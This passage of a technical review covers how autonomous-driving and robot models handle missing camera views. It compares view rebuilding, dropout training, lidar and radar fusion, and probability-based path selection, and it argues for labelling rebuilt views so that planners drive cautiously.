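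The results are similar when several cameras are lost. With five missing, rebuilding raises the overlap for occupied space from 13.6% to 20.2%, but the average overlap across individual classes rises only from 4.5% to 5.5%, compared with 17.2% for the original model with all six cameras. The method recovers a fair amount about where something is but very little about what it is. It also increases prediction time from 0.50 seconds to 0.77 seconds with one view to rebuild and 1.25 seconds with five. At 50 km/h, a car travels nearly four metres in the extra 0.27 seconds needed for a single view.

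With the rear camera missing, a modified version of a second model, TPVFormer, scored 26.7% on pedestrians, compared with 17.1% for the unmodified version. But the modified version led by a similar margin with every camera working (28.9% against 19.6%), so its advantage comes more from being a better model overall than from recovering the missing view.

A model can also cope with fewer cameras without rebuilding the missing views. *Visual Implicit Geometry Transformer for Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows examples in which a model's picture of the surrounding space stays consistent in the areas still visible, even with most of the cameras removed. This aim is more modest than rebuilding, and safer if the system also marks the unseen areas as unknown.

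### Missing-view training for models that act

Nobody appears to have published a driving VLM or VLA trained by dropping views from its surround cameras. The closest work is on robot arms. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) estimates how much a VLA depends on language, vision and motor currents, and uses dropout during training to prepare the model for moments without vision. It notes that researchers have rarely examined a real robot losing vision at random mid-task.

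Jiang and colleagues provide the control that M-BEV lacks. They trained one copy of the robot model GR00T N1.5 on a mixture in which 60% of the examples had all views, 17% lacked the wrist view, 17% lacked both overview cameras and 6% had no images. They gave a second copy the same amount of training on complete views only. Both copies could use the same predicted images during a failure. When the wrist camera failed early in a task, the first copy completed 46% of the tasks it could do with working cameras, and the second 29%. When the overview cameras failed, the figures were 52% and 32%. With every camera working, the two copies did about equally well.

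Another model, π<sub>0.5</sub>, gained less and got slightly worse in some conditions. When all vision was lost, the benefit depended on the task. After an early blackout, the trained GR00T kept 31% of its normal success on small-appliance tasks, up from 11% for the original model. On pick-and-place tasks it kept only 5%, up from zero.

Their system can also predict the missing views for a while. When the overview cameras fail, a second network predicts their images and the wrist image. The wrist camera still works, so the system compares the predicted wrist image with the real one. If they differ too much, or one of three other checks fails, the system stops using the predicted views for the rest of the task and marks the overview cameras as missing.

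On a car, the same check could compare a predicted back view with the real one when the back-left camera has failed. This would detect a prediction that had drifted from the road, but it would miss a motorcycle entirely inside the gap because no other view shows it.

### Lidar, radar and the most likely path

Another sensor pointed at the same stretch of road can supply real evidence. Lidar gives the position and shape of a vehicle in the left lane and radar gives its speed, but neither can detect a traffic light's color. Training also matters for 3D detectors. *MambaFusion* (2026), which combines cameras and lidar, was trained with a whole sensor sometimes dropped, and it keeps 87.9% of its nuScenes Detection Score when all cameras fail and 79.7% when the lidar fails. *MSC-Bench* (2025) tested six 3D detectors and four map-building models under 16 kinds of sensor damage. The models that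 combined cameras and lidar generally did well but struggled when part of the sensor data was missing, especially when the damage affected both sensors.

RoboDriveVLM, a driving VLM by Liao and colleagues, takes camera images alongside bird's-eye-view images made from lidar and radar data. The lidar image encodes height in its colour channels, and the radar image shows speed as lines. Of the six kinds of sensor damage they tested, darkness is closest to a lost camera, because they darkened the camera images and left the lidar data untouched. Intact lidar was evidently not enough to make up for nearly black images, since at the hardest level the model's L2 error rose from 0.39 to 0.91 metres and its collision rate from 0.14% to 0.46%.

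A detector could also pass its findings to a VLM as text, much as Yu and colleagues did with human annotations. In their prompt, they told the model that no objects exist beyond those listed. That is safe when the annotations are complete, but if a detector missed a motorcycle, the model would be told that the motorcycle does not exist. Adding a correct list and drawn 3D boxes raised the overall score from 56.9 to 58.2 but lowered the score on planning questions about objects from 65.1 to 49.8.

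Liao and colleagues also try to find out which sensor to trust. Their model writes one path from lidar alone, one from the cameras alone and one from everything together. It keeps the sequence of tokens with the highest joint probability:

*S*\* = the sequence *S*<sup>(*k*)</sup> with the largest ∏ *P*(*s*<sub>*i*</sub> | *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)

*k* stands for lidar, cameras or all sensors. Before the main test, the model adapts to damaged data using 32 samples, with the chosen sequence as the training target.

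Selecting the more probable path can favour a confident fabrication. Suppose a lorry has stopped ahead and every camera image is black. The camera-only path continues straight on at a steady speed, the most common path in the training data, and each of its 20 tokens has a probability of 0.95. The lidar path responds to the lorry. Seventeen of its tokens also have a probability of 0.95, but at the other three the model splits probability between braking and steering round, and the token it writes has a probability of only 0.5. The camera-only path is therefore (0.95 / 0.5)³ ≈ 6.9 times as likely and is selected, even though it ignores the lorry. Because the selected path becomes a training target, training would also reinforce the mistake.

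These numbers are invented, but the rule allows this outcome. A token's probability depends on how predictable the text is, and a default answer is very predictable. Liao and colleagues explain that an older adaptation method doesn't suit language models because these models' confidence is "inherently high" and linked to the length of the output.

Mammen and colleagues found a similar problem in question answering. Glare lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on nuScenes questions from 42.1% to 29.5%, while the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 49.5 to 63.4 percentage points. If that gap is all overconfidence, the model's average confidence barely changed, from about 92% with clean images to 93% in glare.

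The adaptation cut the average collision rate on dark images from 0.25% to 0.19%. The rule works only if damage makes the camera path less predictable. Partial damage may do this, but whether a completely black image does is untested. A fault detector would avoid this problem by removing the camera-only path from the comparison as soon as all the cameras go dark. The choice is harder when one camera out of six is dead, because the five good images can make a path look well supported even where it crosses the area the dead camera should cover.

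### Rebuild the view or slow down

A moving car has to act even when images are missing, which is one reason to rebuild them. Stopping in a live lane is dangerous, and a system that braked for every lost frame would be unusable. A single lost frame lasts a twelfth of a second, during which the street hardly changes. Rebuilding can also protect the information from the other cameras, as the recovery in PETRv2's position error suggests. If the car has to pull over, a rough idea of where the road continues is better than none.

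The drawback of rebuilding missing features is that downstream modules process them as if they were real. A planner that receives six complete sets of features therefore gets no signal to slow down. *M²-Occ* reports as a success that its method "successfully hallucinates the drivable surface" when the front camera is missing, but in a VLM the same behaviour would count as a fabricated answer.

In an invented example, 100 lane changes are planned, and in five of them a motorcycle is in the area a dead camera no longer covers. A rebuilt view shows two of the five motorcycles and raises no false alarms, so it looks clear 98 times, including three when a motorcycle is there. The chance of a motorcycle when the view looks clear is therefore 3.1%, down from 5% with no view at all. With a working camera that finds 95% of motorcycles, that chance would be 0.26%. A planner that treats the rebuilt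 view as a real one therefore underestimates the danger about twelvefold.

The two sides are easier to reconcile if the rebuilt view is labeled as rebuilt and the planner uses it only to drive more cautiously. If a car appears in the rebuilt view, the planner should brake or stay in lane, since a false alarm does little harm, but it should not treat an empty rebuilt view as evidence that changing lanes is safe. The system can bridge a few lost frames, but after a second or so it should treat the back-left view as missing and keep the car out of the left lane until a working sensor covers that area. If the front camera has failed, staying in lane isn't enough, and the system should use the rebuilt view only to bring the car to a stop in a safe place.

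No published closed-loop test seems to compare these policies on a driving VLA. Such a test would have to count needless stops as well as collisions, because otherwise a car that brakes for every missing image would score best.
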